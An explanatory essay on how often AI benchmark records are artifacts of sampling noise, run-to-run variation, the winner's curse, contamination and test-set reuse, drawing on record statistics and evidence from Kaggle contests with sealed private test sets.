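# How Often Benchmark Records Are Artifacts of Noise and Test-Set Reuse

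## What a benchmark record is and how it can be false

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a fixed grading method, that researchers use to compare AI models. The idea comes from machine learning, where developers split their data into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to build the model in whatever way they like, then measure the model on the test set, which should contain only material it has not learned from. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that the whole field depends on. The model's score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of test tasks it gets right. A leaderboard is a public table of these scores, ranked from highest to lowest. A record, or "state-of-the-art result", is a score higher than any reported before it.

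SWE-bench Verified is a typical modern benchmark. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a description of a problem in a real open-source program and the program's code from before the problem was fixed. The model has to write the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model never sees the automated tests that check the fix, and that it passes the task only if its code passes all of them. A model that passes 390 tasks scores 78%.

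Researchers have a professional reason to announce records. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models, so that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best. *Position* (Oh, 2026) reports that the share of papers at major AI conferences that mention "state-of-the-art" in the abstract frequently exceeds 30%. Companies also announce records to customers and investors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from September 2026, calls the new model state-of-the-art in six fields, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as state-of-the-art on "nearly all tested benchmarks". Second place can make a headline too. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken two rivals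 that scored 60 and 59 points on the firm's combined index.

Readers often have no way to tell whether a one-point lead on such a table is large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described a "highest number is best" mentality, in which authors print the top score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead is larger than chance would produce.

### Three questions about a record

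One can ask three questions about a record, and the answers can differ. Is the score accurate? Is the new record holder better than the model it displaced? Over the long run, do models improve from year to year by roughly as much as the rising scores suggest?

Miller proposes treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. A model's score on the test is then an estimate of its true average on that population. Inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the true average. A record is false if the new holder's true average is no higher than the previous holder's.

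A record can be inflated without being false. Suppose the old record holder would solve 75% of all tasks of this kind, and a new model would solve 77%. The 500 tasks in the test happen to be slightly easier than average, so the two models score 78% and 80%. Both scores are inflated by 3 points, but the new model is still better by the 2 points that the leaderboard shows.

A record can also be false because the old holder scored below its true average by chance. Suppose the old holder's true average is 78%, but it scored 77%. A new model that scores exactly its true average of 77.6% then sets a record, even though its true average is lower than the old holder's.

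The inflated-but-true case occurs in practice. Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that in image recognition, model rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. Those leaderboards were therefore mostly reliable for choosing a model, but not for estimating how often it would be right in a new setting.

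"False" also has a narrow meaning here, since it concerns only the population of tasks behind one particular test, while readers may take "state-of-the-art" to imply more. Oh lists some of these further implications: the improvement is large enough to matter, the model wins on most of the component tasks, and its lead would survive the removal of a dataset or two. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of these checks.

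Which model holds the record can also depend on the choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models on every possible selection of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks. The 70 selections produced six different winners. A model that wins on one selection and loses on another may hold a true record on the first, but that record is less impressive than the announcement implies.

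### How precise a score on 500 tasks is

The standard error is the typical size of the noise in a score. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that solves 78% of 500 tasks, this gives √(0.78 × 0.22/500) ≈ 0.0185, or 1.85 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a score of 78% is compatible with a true average between about 74% and 82%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

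It is easier to establish which of two models is better than to establish how good either one is. If the models had sat separate tests of 500 tasks, their errors would combine to √(1.85² + 1.85²), about 2.6 points. But models on one leaderboard normally face the same tasks, and a run of easy tasks helps both. A paired comparison exploits this by going through the test task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or that both fail, drop out, and only the disagreements count. When the models disagree on a share d of the tasks and are otherwise nearly level, the standard error of the difference between them is approximately

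√(d/n)

With disagreement on 10% of 500 tasks, that is √(0.10/500) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

Suppose the new model leads by 0.8 points, which is four tasks. Of the 50 tasks that only one of the two models solved, the new model solved 27 and the old model solved 23. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about two times in three. The lead would have to be around 2.8 points, or 14 tasks, to pass the conventional 5% test for statistical significance.

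Disagreement on 10% of the tasks is, if anything, a low estimate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many tests, including SWE-bench Verified, and found, as a rule of thumb, that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. At a score of 78%, that is again 1.85 points, which corresponds to disagreement on roughly 17% of the tasks.

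The simple formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When questions come in related groups, a model that gets one right tends to get others in the group right, so the test contains less information than the same number of independent questions would. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, once he allowed for the grouping. The tasks in SWE-bench all come from 12 software projects, so the formula may somewhat understate the standard error there as well.

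### Where the errors come from

Sampling noise is the error that comes from testing on a finite sample of tasks. It pushes scores down as often as up, so it makes any single score imprecise without inflating scores in general. Comparing two models task by task on the same test cancels the noise they share, but what remains can easily reverse the order of two models that are nearly level. Sampling noise has fairly little effect on the long-run trend, since a climb of 15 points over a year is many times the standard error. Reducing it requires more tasks, because rerunning the same test uses the same sample.

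Run-to-run noise is the variation between repeated trainings or repeated evaluations of the same method. A language model generally picks its words partly at random, and a small early difference can change the steps it takes later. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding systems ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing nothing between runs. One system's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. The gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points across all the systems and settings they tried, and setting the deliberate randomness in word choice to zero did not eliminate it.

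This affects the score and the order in the same way as sampling noise, and it is also small compared with a long-run rise in scores. Simply adding the two together would double count, because Wang shows that the variance of a score splits into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's varying answers, and the 1.85 points above already include both. They don't include the variation from retraining the model. Averaging over several runs reduces run-to-run noise, but small gains can take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain about 36.

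The winner's curse is the inflation that comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that each model's score is right on average before the models are ranked. The model that then ranks first does so partly through ability and partly through luck. This happens even with two equally able models. If they disagree on 10% of 500 tasks, the higher score will exceed their true average by a little under 0.6 points on average. The inflation grows as more models are compared. On 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues estimated that the top score was inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points.

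This mainly affects the accuracy of the score. The top scorer is usually still the best guess at the best model, though it may be a poor guess when many models compete. The trend from year to year changes little, because the inflation cancels out if it is about the same for every record holder.

Test-set reuse means scoring models repeatedly on the same test set and using earlier scores to choose later models. A developer who tries a hundred small changes and keeps those that raise the score will keep some that help in general and some that help only on these particular tasks. Gains of the second kind are called adaptive overfitting. They disappear on a fresh test set, which is a new test collected in the same way as the old one that the models' developers have not seen. Adaptive overfitting requires someone to act on the scores, but the developer doesn't have to see any answers, because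 the scores alone give enough feedback.

For this reason, statisticians would keep the test set private, but machine learning researchers publish theirs online. Hardt's essay counts more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. In principle, such reuse can affect all three answers, though how much harm it does in practice is an empirical question. It inflates the score. It can put the wrong model on top if one team has tuned against the test set harder than another, though the order may survive if everyone has tuned equally. Unlike the winner's curse, it can also accumulate as each new model builds on its predecessors' lucky adjustments, so part of a steady rise in scores may not be real progress.

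Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or specific wording from the problem statement for at least some of them. Contamination inflates scores, and it can also change how models rank, because they differ in what they happened to train on. Hardt's essay compares this to choosing between a worse student who prepared for the exam and a better one who did not.

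Contamination worries people most when it affects the trend in scores. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and it stopped reporting its scores on that benchmark. Standard errors can't reveal this problem, because a contaminated model can score 78% on every run and have a narrow error bar.

### What a private test set removes

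The common remedy is to keep the test set secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private test sets to its index in September and gave held-out tests greater weight, "to prevent gaming". Secrecy prevents contamination for as long as it holds, since nobody can train on tasks that have not been released. It makes adaptive overfitting harder but does not rule it out. If the operator returns a score for every submission, developers can still tune their models to raise that score without seeing the tasks.

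A secret test is still a finite sample, the models still vary from run to run, and Xu and colleagues note that the bias from ranking noisy scores persists on private benchmarks. Secrecy may even increase the standard error, because private tasks are expensive to write, which gives operators a reason to write fewer. Outsiders also cannot run a paired comparison unless the operator publishes results task by task, so they have to use the cruder 2.6 points where 1.4 might have been available.

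## How many records chance alone would produce

Suppose 100 developers enter a model on the same leaderboard, one after another, and all the models are equally good. Noise still makes their scores differ, so sometimes a new entry will beat every earlier one and its developer will announce a record. On average, chance alone would produce about four of these records.

### The ordering argument

The proof doesn't require knowing how the noise is distributed. If no two of the first n scores are equal, the models are equally good, and their errors are independent, then every order of the scores is equally likely, and each entry has a 1/n chance of being the highest. The n-th entry sets a record exactly when it is the highest of the first n, so its chance of setting a record is 1/n.

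The first entry is a record automatically, the second is a record half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. The average number of records among n entries is the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 entries the sum is about 5.2. The first record displaces nobody, which leaves 4.2 changes at the top, all of them false records. As Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains, the result is the same for any continuous distribution of noise.

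A longer test therefore does not reduce the number of chance records among equal models. Increasing the test from 500 tasks to 50,000 would cut the standard error by a factor of ten, and the typical winning margin would shrink with it, but there would still be about 5.2 records.

The number of records varies from one leaderboard to another. Krug's *Records in a changing world* shows that in this setting, an entry's chance of setting a record does not depend on whether earlier entries set one. The variances of the individual steps therefore add up, and the standard deviation for 100 entries is about 1.9, so a count of three or seven would be unremarkable.

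Going from n entries to 2n adds about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 chance records, however large n is. The old record survives the doubling exactly half the time, because the highest of the 2n scores is equally likely to be in the first half or the second. Chance records become rarer per entry, but a field that doubles its entries at regular intervals keeps producing them at a steady pace.

Krug gives the general rule for equally good entries that arrive in batches. The chance that a batch contains a new record is the size of the batch divided by the number of all entries so far, including that batch. If the batches grow by a factor a each time, this chance settles at (a − 1)/a. For example, if each year brings twice as many entries as the last, the chance of a new record settles at one half per year. M. C. K. Yang introduced this model to test whether a growing population could explain how often Olympic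 records were broken. He estimated that the population grew about 8% between Games, which gives roughly a 7% chance of a record in each event. That was too low to explain the actual frequency.

### Adding real progress

In the linear drift model, the score of the n-th entry is

Xₙ = Yₙ + cn

where Yₙ is noise and c is the real improvement from each entry to the next. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, work out how often records occur under this model. When c is positive, and the noise is not so wild that its average is infinite, the chance of a record no longer falls towards zero. It levels off at a limiting record rate.

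For most kinds of noise nobody has found an exact formula. An exception is Gumbel noise, which follows a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. There the n-th entry sets a record with probability

(1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−nc))

which approaches 1 − e^(−c) as n grows. The unit for c is the scale of the noise, about 0.78 of its standard deviation. Suppose c is 0.1, so that each entry improves on the last by a small fraction of the noise. The hundredth entry then sets a record 9.5% of the time, where chance alone would give 1%. Over all 100 entries the expected number of records rises from 5.2 to 12.3.

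For very slow progress Franke and colleagues derive a correction to the 1/n law. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the chance of a record is approximately

1/n + c · (2√π/e²) · √ln(n²/8π)

At n = 100 the second term is about 1.17c. Progress of a thousandth of a standard deviation per entry would raise the hundredth entry's chance of setting a record from 1% to about 1.12%, a difference too small to detect on a single leaderboard. The formula holds only while the total improvement, nc, is small compared with the noise. It also converges slowly, so the researchers' simulations deviate from it noticeably.

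Climate researchers have tested the model on temperatures. They treat each year's temperature on one calendar day at one weather station as an entry, and let c stand for the warming per year. Wergen describes a study of 202 European stations between 1975 and 2005, where the warming was about 0.015 standard deviations a year. At that rate, the formula predicts about 42% more heat records after 30 years than in a stable climate, and the study found about 40% more.

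The excess is much larger when the noise is smaller. Yearly averages of global temperature fluctuate far less than the temperature on a given day in one town, and Wergen cites an estimate that warming had raised the rate of records in the global average by around 2,800% over the preceding decade. Similarly, adding tasks to a benchmark reduces noise, so real progress produces records more often, but the number of chance records among equal models stays the same.

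The drift model cannot produce false records, because each entry is better than every earlier one by construction. Noise only decides which entries set records. On a real leaderboard, weaker models often arrive after stronger ones, and false records come from these weaker models. A record rate well above 1/n is therefore evidence that the field is improving, but it does not give the share of records that are false.

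### Requiring a margin

One obvious remedy is to count a record only if it beats the old one by some fixed amount δ. Probability theorists call these δ-records. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, show that with Gumbel noise and no progress, the n-th entry sets a δ-record with probability

1/((n − 1)e^δ + 1)

When δ equals one unit of the noise scale, the hundredth entry's chance of setting a record falls from 1% to 0.37%. But the margin also blocks records that real progress would have produced. With the earlier drift of 0.1, the limiting record rate falls from 9.5% to 3.7%. The margin removes about three-fifths of the records in both cases, so it barely helps to tell a progressing field from a stagnant one.

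A required margin works better when large errors are rarer than under Gumbel noise, as they are with normally distributed errors. Wergen explains that successive chance records then lie closer together, so a fixed margin excludes a growing share of them. Gouet and colleagues prove that the rate of δ-records stays above zero for any margin if progress is steady and the noise has a finite average and no upper limit. Errors on a benchmark of several hundred tasks are roughly normal, so a required margin should eventually exclude most chance records while still allowing records that reflect real progress.

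So far every entry has been an independent draw, but developers often build a new model by modifying an old one. In the extreme case, the scores follow a random walk: each score equals the previous one plus a change that is as likely to hurt as to help. The average number of records then grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 11 after 100 steps.

In *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error*, Edery, Kostinski and colleagues (2013) found in simulations that more measurement noise produced more spurious records. Requiring each new record to beat the previous one by a margin reduced the number of records. If the steps follow an exponential distribution, a margin equal to the average step leaves only 37% of them. In both cases, the number of records still grew with the square root of the number of steps. In these simulations,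 a noisy new measurement only had to beat the highest true position so far. On a leaderboard, a new model has to beat the highest noisy score, which is usually a lucky one, so noise should create fewer spurious records there than in the simulations.

### Why a lucky record counts in sport

Wergen reports that Gembris and colleagues tested track and field records against the hypothesis that athletes had not improved. For each event, they estimated the average and spread of performances, then compared the actual records with those expected if ability had stayed constant. They could not rule out constant ability in 50% to 80% of the events.

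This seems to conflict with *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017), which examined 171 series of records from sport, games, biology and technology and found that repeated draws from an unchanging distribution could reproduce almost none of them. Part of the explanation is probably that the study included only series with at least ten new records. By the 1/n law, about 12,000 equally good attempts produce ten records on average, so series with that many records mostly come from distributions that changed.

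Luck undermines a benchmark record in a way that it doesn't undermine a sporting or temperature record. If a sprinter of unchanged ability has a perfect day and runs the fastest 100 metres in history, the record stands because it is a fact about that race, just as a record temperature is a fact about that day. A benchmark score matters mainly as an estimate of a model's ability, so if a model came first only because the 500 tasks happened to suit it, anyone who chooses it for other work has been misled.

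### The chance that a particular record is false

Counting records cannot identify the false ones. For a single record one can start from its margin. Let d now stand for the new model's observed lead in points, and s for the paired standard error of that lead. The observed lead equals the true lead plus a normally distributed error of typical size s. Suppose that before the test every value of the true lead seemed equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. After the test, the plausible values of the true lead form a normal distribution centred on d with standard deviation s. The record is false if the true lead is zero or less, and the probability of that is

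Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

According to Xu and colleagues, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. If the new and previous top models disagree on 10% of the 500 tasks, s is 1.41 points, and the probability that a record with a 0.8-point lead is false is Φ(−0.57) ≈ 0.285.

A flat prior is generous to the new model, because it treats a true gain of 20 points as no less plausible than a gain of half a point. Suppose instead that true gains follow a normal distribution centred at zero with standard deviation t. Small gains are then more common than large ones, and half of all new attempts are worse than the current leader. The probability becomes

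Φ(−(d/s) · t/√(t² + s²))

If t is 1 point, the same 0.8-point lead is false with probability 0.37. The table gives the probability for other leads, and also for the larger standard error of 1.85 points from Wang's rule of thumb.

| Observed lead | s = 1.41, flat prior | s = 1.41, t = 1 | s = 1.85, flat prior | s = 1.85, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 44% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| 0.8 points | 29% | 37% | 33% | 42% |
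| 2 points | 8% | 21% | 14% | 30% |
| 2.8 points | 2% | 13% | 7% | 24% |
| 4 points | 0.2% | 5% | 2% | 15% |

Under any of these assumptions, a one-task lead of 0.2 points is only slightly more likely to be real than false. For larger leads, the answer depends heavily on the prior. A prior centred at zero may suit a small change to the software around an existing model, but it is probably too pessimistic for a new generation of models trained with far more computing power. If true gains centre on 1 point instead, with the same spread, the probability that the 0.8-point lead is false falls from 0.37 to 0.13. People who accept the same scores may therefore disagree about a narrow record because they differ on how often this kind of attempt succeeds.

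### Lucky leaders and repeated attempts

These calculations treat the errors in the two scores alike, but the winner's curse has probably inflated the old record holder's score, so a newcomer has to beat that model's true score plus the inflation. If the inflation is 0.6 points, as with the higher of two equal models' scores, then a newcomer that makes one attempt and leads by 0.8 points probably has a true lead of about 1.4 points. Under the flat prior, and leaving s unchanged for simplicity, the probability of a false record falls from 0.285 to about 0.16.

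The advantage disappears if the challenger also had many tries. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score. If their errors are as independent as those of rival models, the best score is inflated by about 1.5 points. The estimated true lead is then the observed 0.8 points, plus 0.6 for the old leader's luck, minus 1.5 for the challenger's, or about −0.1 points, so the record is slightly more likely to be false than true. Versions of one model usually make similar errors, so the real inflation would tend to be smaller.

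Under Krug's rule for batches, a developer who makes one attempt against 20 earlier models of equal quality has a 1/21 chance of setting a record, or about 5%. With ten attempts, the chance rises to 10/30, or about 33%.

In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) study how the number of attempts affects the winning score. Their example is a contest to predict coin tosses with a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. No method can predict coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average. A single guesser has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 tosses right, but among 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. The winning method would then appear to be at least 90% accurate.

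They then simulate a more realistic contest, in which 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, are tested on 3,000 items. The winner scores 91.7% on average. The average is 91.4% with 100 classifiers and 92.0% with 5,000, so the inflation grows slowly with the number of classifiers. Test size matters more. The winner averages 92.9% on a test of 1,000 items and 91.0% on a test of 10,000.

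Møllersen and Holsbø also consider a new entrant that is truly better than the others in this contest. Its true accuracy is about 91.1%, which would count as a significant improvement over any one of them. But it reaches the winner's average score only 10% of the time, so such an improvement would usually look like a failure. A leaderboard with many entrants can therefore obscure real progress, in addition to showing progress that isn't real.

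These figures assume that the classifiers are equally good and make independent errors. When Møllersen and Holsbø made the errors as similar as those of leading image-recognition models, the winner's average score fell from 91.7% to 91.4%. When they also let the true accuracies vary, while keeping the best classifier's expected accuracy at 90%, it fell to 91.0%, which is still one percentage point too high.

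Their correction pulls all the published scores towards a common value, a technique called James–Stein shrinkage, and treats the results as candidate true accuracies. It then simulates contests between classifiers with those accuracies, and adjusts the strength of the pull until the simulated winner's average score matches the real winner's score. The highest candidate accuracy after this adjustment is the corrected estimate of the best performance.

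They applied this to contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a given dataset. In a contest to predict obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test cases, the correction lowered the estimate of the best accuracy from 91.16% to 90.50%, a figure that about a quarter of the teams had exceeded. In a contest to detect melanoma, the score was the probability that a model ranked a random melanoma image above a random harmless one. The correction lowered the best score from 0.949 to 0.899, a large change because the test contained few melanomas. That analysis assumed independent errors, so it overstates the inflation. In a third contest, on diseased cassava leaves, the winner was so far ahead that luck was an unlikely explanation, and the method does not suit such outliers.

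The correction is also only approximate. In the simulation with equal and independent classifiers, it lowered the winner's score from 91.7% to 91.25%, although the true value was 90%. In the most realistic simulation, it removed about half the inflation. It addresses only whether the winning score is accurate, and Møllersen and Holsbø do not dispute that the melanoma winners deserved first place.

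### Where leaderboards depart from the theory

Models on a leaderboard face the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. But if all pairs of equally good models are equally similar, every order of the scores is still equally likely and the 1/n law holds. The shared error moves all the scores up or down together, which shrinks the margins without changing the number of records. The law fails when some models resemble each other more than others do. Ten variants of one base model that solve nearly the same tasks amount to fewer than ten independent attempts. Wergen describes a similar pattern in share prices, where a group of stocks set records as a smaller number of independent stocks would.

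Hidden failures are a more serious problem, because the law depends on n and outsiders don't know n. Berdahl and colleagues note that many series preserve the records but not the attempts that fell short, and Wergen cites this as a reason athletics data are hard to analyse. Suppose a leaderboard shows 20 entries, ten of which were records when they appeared. Chance predicts 3.6 records in 20 attempts, so ten would be strong evidence of progress if no attempts were hidden. But if developers submit only when they expect to win, most visible entries will be records whether or not models are improving. A thousand attempts by equally good models would produce 7.5 records on average. Hidden failures could therefore account for several of the ten records, but it would probably take a very large number of failures to account for all ten.

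The proof also assumes that scores never tie, but benchmark scores sometimes do. On 500 tasks with one attempt each, scores move in steps of 0.2 points, and two equally good models that disagree on 50 tasks will tie about 11% of the time. If ties don't count as records, chance will produce somewhat fewer records than the law predicts. American weather stations recorded temperatures in whole degrees Fahrenheit, and Wergen reports that this rounding affected the number of records enough that it could have masked the effect of warming.

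No published work appears to have compared the number of records in the history of AI benchmarks with the number chance would produce. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) came closest in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They gathered 1,552 improvements in the best result across 435 benchmarks and modelled the size of the next improvement, but took each reported record at face value. Their fitted curve implies that improvements shrink as records accumulate, with the tenth typically about a quarter the size of the first on a scale that allows for the limits at 0% and 100%.

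If the standard error of a comparison stays about the same while the margins shrink, the ratio d/s falls, and later records on a benchmark are more likely to be false than early ones. Shrinking margins do not prove that progress has slowed, because successive records from pure, normally distributed noise also get closer together. Telling the two explanations apart requires the dates and scores of failed attempts as well as those of the records.

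## Kaggle competitions: public scores against sealed final tests

The contest website Kaggle stores unsuccessful submissions as well as successful ones, and it scores each one twice. The organiser publishes a training set with the answers and a test set without them, and contestants submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle randomly divides the test items into a public part and a private part, and doesn't tell contestants which items are in which. During the contest, contestants see each submission's score on the public part, and a leaderboard ranks teams by that score. Kaggle reveals the private scores only after the contest closes, and those scores decide who wins.

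Each contest is therefore a natural experiment on test-set reuse. Contestants can tune their models to the public part for months, but they get no feedback from the private part until it is too late to use, so the private part serves as a fresh test set. If a submission scores 85% on the public part and 82% on the private part, the difference comes from sampling noise, adaptive overfitting or both. Over many contests, noise should make the private score the higher one as often as the public score, whereas overfitting always raises the public score relative to the private one.

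### How much reuse can inflate a score

Reuse does little harm if developers choose all their models before they see any scores. With k such models and n test items, the probability that even one score is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

On a test of 4,000 items, a single model's score is within 2.1 points of its true average with 95% confidence. For the same confidence that all of 1,000 models' scores are within the margin, it grows only to 3.6 points.

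The guarantee fails when developers use earlier scores to choose later models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly it can fail with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. In a contest with yes/no answers, the attacker

1. submits k random sets of answers,
2. keeps those that score at least 50%, and
3. answers each item by a majority vote of the sets kept.

With 4,000 public items, a random set of answers scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The sets that the attacker keeps average about 50.6%, so each contains a little information about the public answers. The majority vote combines these small advantages, while much of the random error cancels out.

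Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain from k submissions on n test items is at least of order √(k/n). For k well below n, a normal approximation puts it at about 0.225 · √(k/n). On 4,000 items, 100 submissions would bring the public score to about 53.6%, and 1,000 would bring it to about 61%. Picking the best of 1,000 random sets would give only about 52.6%, so most of that gain comes from combining the feedback.

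Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 4,000 public and 8,000 private items. It strongly inflated the public score, while the private score stayed near 50%. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places gave no protection, because the attack works as long as scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of public items, or 1.6 percentage points here.

### Reporting only clear improvements

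Blum and Hardt's remedy is a rule called the Ladder. A contestant sees a new score only if it beats that contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the previous best.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so with a margin of one point, a contestant can see about 100 improvements at most, however many models they submit. All the other replies reveal only that the new model was not clearly better. A smaller margin makes the displayed score more precise but gives away more information about the test set. With the best compromise, the error of the displayed score is at most of order

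(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions, k, only through log k, whereas the attack on an ordinary leaderboard made the error grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n). The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. Other researchers had already shown that, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient method can accurately score all the models when more than about n² are chosen in response to earlier scores.

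A second version of the Ladder needs no preset margin. It reports a new score if the improvement exceeds one paired standard error, a significance level of roughly 15%. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to this version, but the error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of k random submissions. Random submissions produce only about log k improvements, as with chance records among equal models.

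Blum and Hardt then applied this version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private items. The rankings hardly changed. In the private top ten, the sixth and eighth places swapped. Because the contest had shown little overfitting, the trial established only that the Ladder does little harm in such a contest. Its protection against overfitting was tested only in the simulation. Blum and Hardt also used the private items to compare the first-ranked submission on the public leaderboard with each of the others in the top ten. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

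Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) showed in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* that a contestant with unlimited submissions can still overfit severely when the Ladder is used with a small test set. They proposed adding randomness to the reported scores.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reuse is sometimes harmless where no one enforces such a rule. Researchers who check only whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the rule themselves. That protection is weaker where researchers build on gains smaller than the noise, such as the 0.8-point gain of a typical record on SWE-bench Verified.

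### What 120 contests showed

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) tested how much overfitting happens in practice, using 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Thirty-four used accuracy as the measure, and the rest used four other measures. Earlier evidence came mainly from two vision benchmarks whose test sets researchers had rebuilt, and the new images might have differed from the old ones. Kaggle's random splits largely avoid that problem.

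Roelofs and colleagues compared each submission's public score with its private score. They looked most closely at the four contests scored by accuracy that had the most submissions.

| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Scores nearly equal |
| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public higher by about 1 point |
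| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private higher by about 1 point |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Scores nearly equal |

Public and private scores rose together in all four contests, so the progress during each contest was real. If overfitting had been widespread, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising. The gaps between the two scores were small even among the top 10% of submissions by public score, which should be the most closely tuned to the public part of the test set.

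Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how likely each gap was to arise by chance. They randomly divided a submission's total mistakes between two parts the same sizes as the public and final test sets, and found the probability of a gap at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, about 5% of submissions should have a probability below 5%, about 10% a probability below 10%, and so on.

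The voting contest roughly fitted this prediction, but most of the other results did not, because too many submissions had improbably large gaps. The excess was greatest among the top 10% and smallest among each team's first submission, as reuse would produce. Some of the excess can be explained without reuse. Many contestants use the same software, so their submissions share errors and their gaps are not independent. And with about 200,000 test items, even a trivial difference between the two parts is statistically significant.

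In most of the 34 accuracy contests, the average gap across all submissions was within 2 points of zero, and the gaps were spread about evenly on either side. Five contests had larger gaps, with higher scores on the public part. In one, on detecting the surface under a robot, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A third had just 90 public items, and the last two had 209 and 100 private items. In these five contests the gap shrank among the very best submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues did not count them as adaptive overfitting. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

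In the 86 contests scored with other measures, most gaps were also near zero, with a few outliers. Kaggle's data did not include results for individual items, so Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate how much of the variation was noise.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) concluded that the contests showed "little to no signs" of adaptive overfitting. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, one reviewer proposed a more precise conclusion, that there is strong evidence of overfitting but its extent is mild. That fits the significance tests better. Another reviewer objected to setting aside the contest with seven people. Splitting the data by person is realistic because a useful model has to work on people it has never seen, and in this reviewer's experience overfitting is worst when the two parts of the data differ slightly.

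Small test sets can give misleading scores. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* reports a contest based on scans of head and neck tumours in which the public leader had a perfect score of 1.0 but finished last on the private part with 0.52, where random guessing gives 0.5. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes a contest with only 198 patients in the public part. One participant worked out every patient's diagnosis from the reported scores and shared the method, and several others used it to get perfect public scores.

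### Why the damage was so small

In theory, far more overfitting is possible than Roelofs and colleagues found. Attackers pooling 24,263 submissions on a yes/no test with 3,171 public items, the size of the speech contest, could have reached a public score of about 94% by guesswork.

But no single team made nearly that many submissions. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) covers 57 Kaggle contests with cash prizes that ran between 2010 and 2016. The average team made 16.5 submissions, and teams in the top quarter made about 40. On 4,000 public items, even the majority-vote attack gains only about 2.2 points from 40 submissions. Teams also share code on Kaggle, so information about the public part can spread between them. But most contestants are trying to solve the problem and use only a fraction of the information in the scores.

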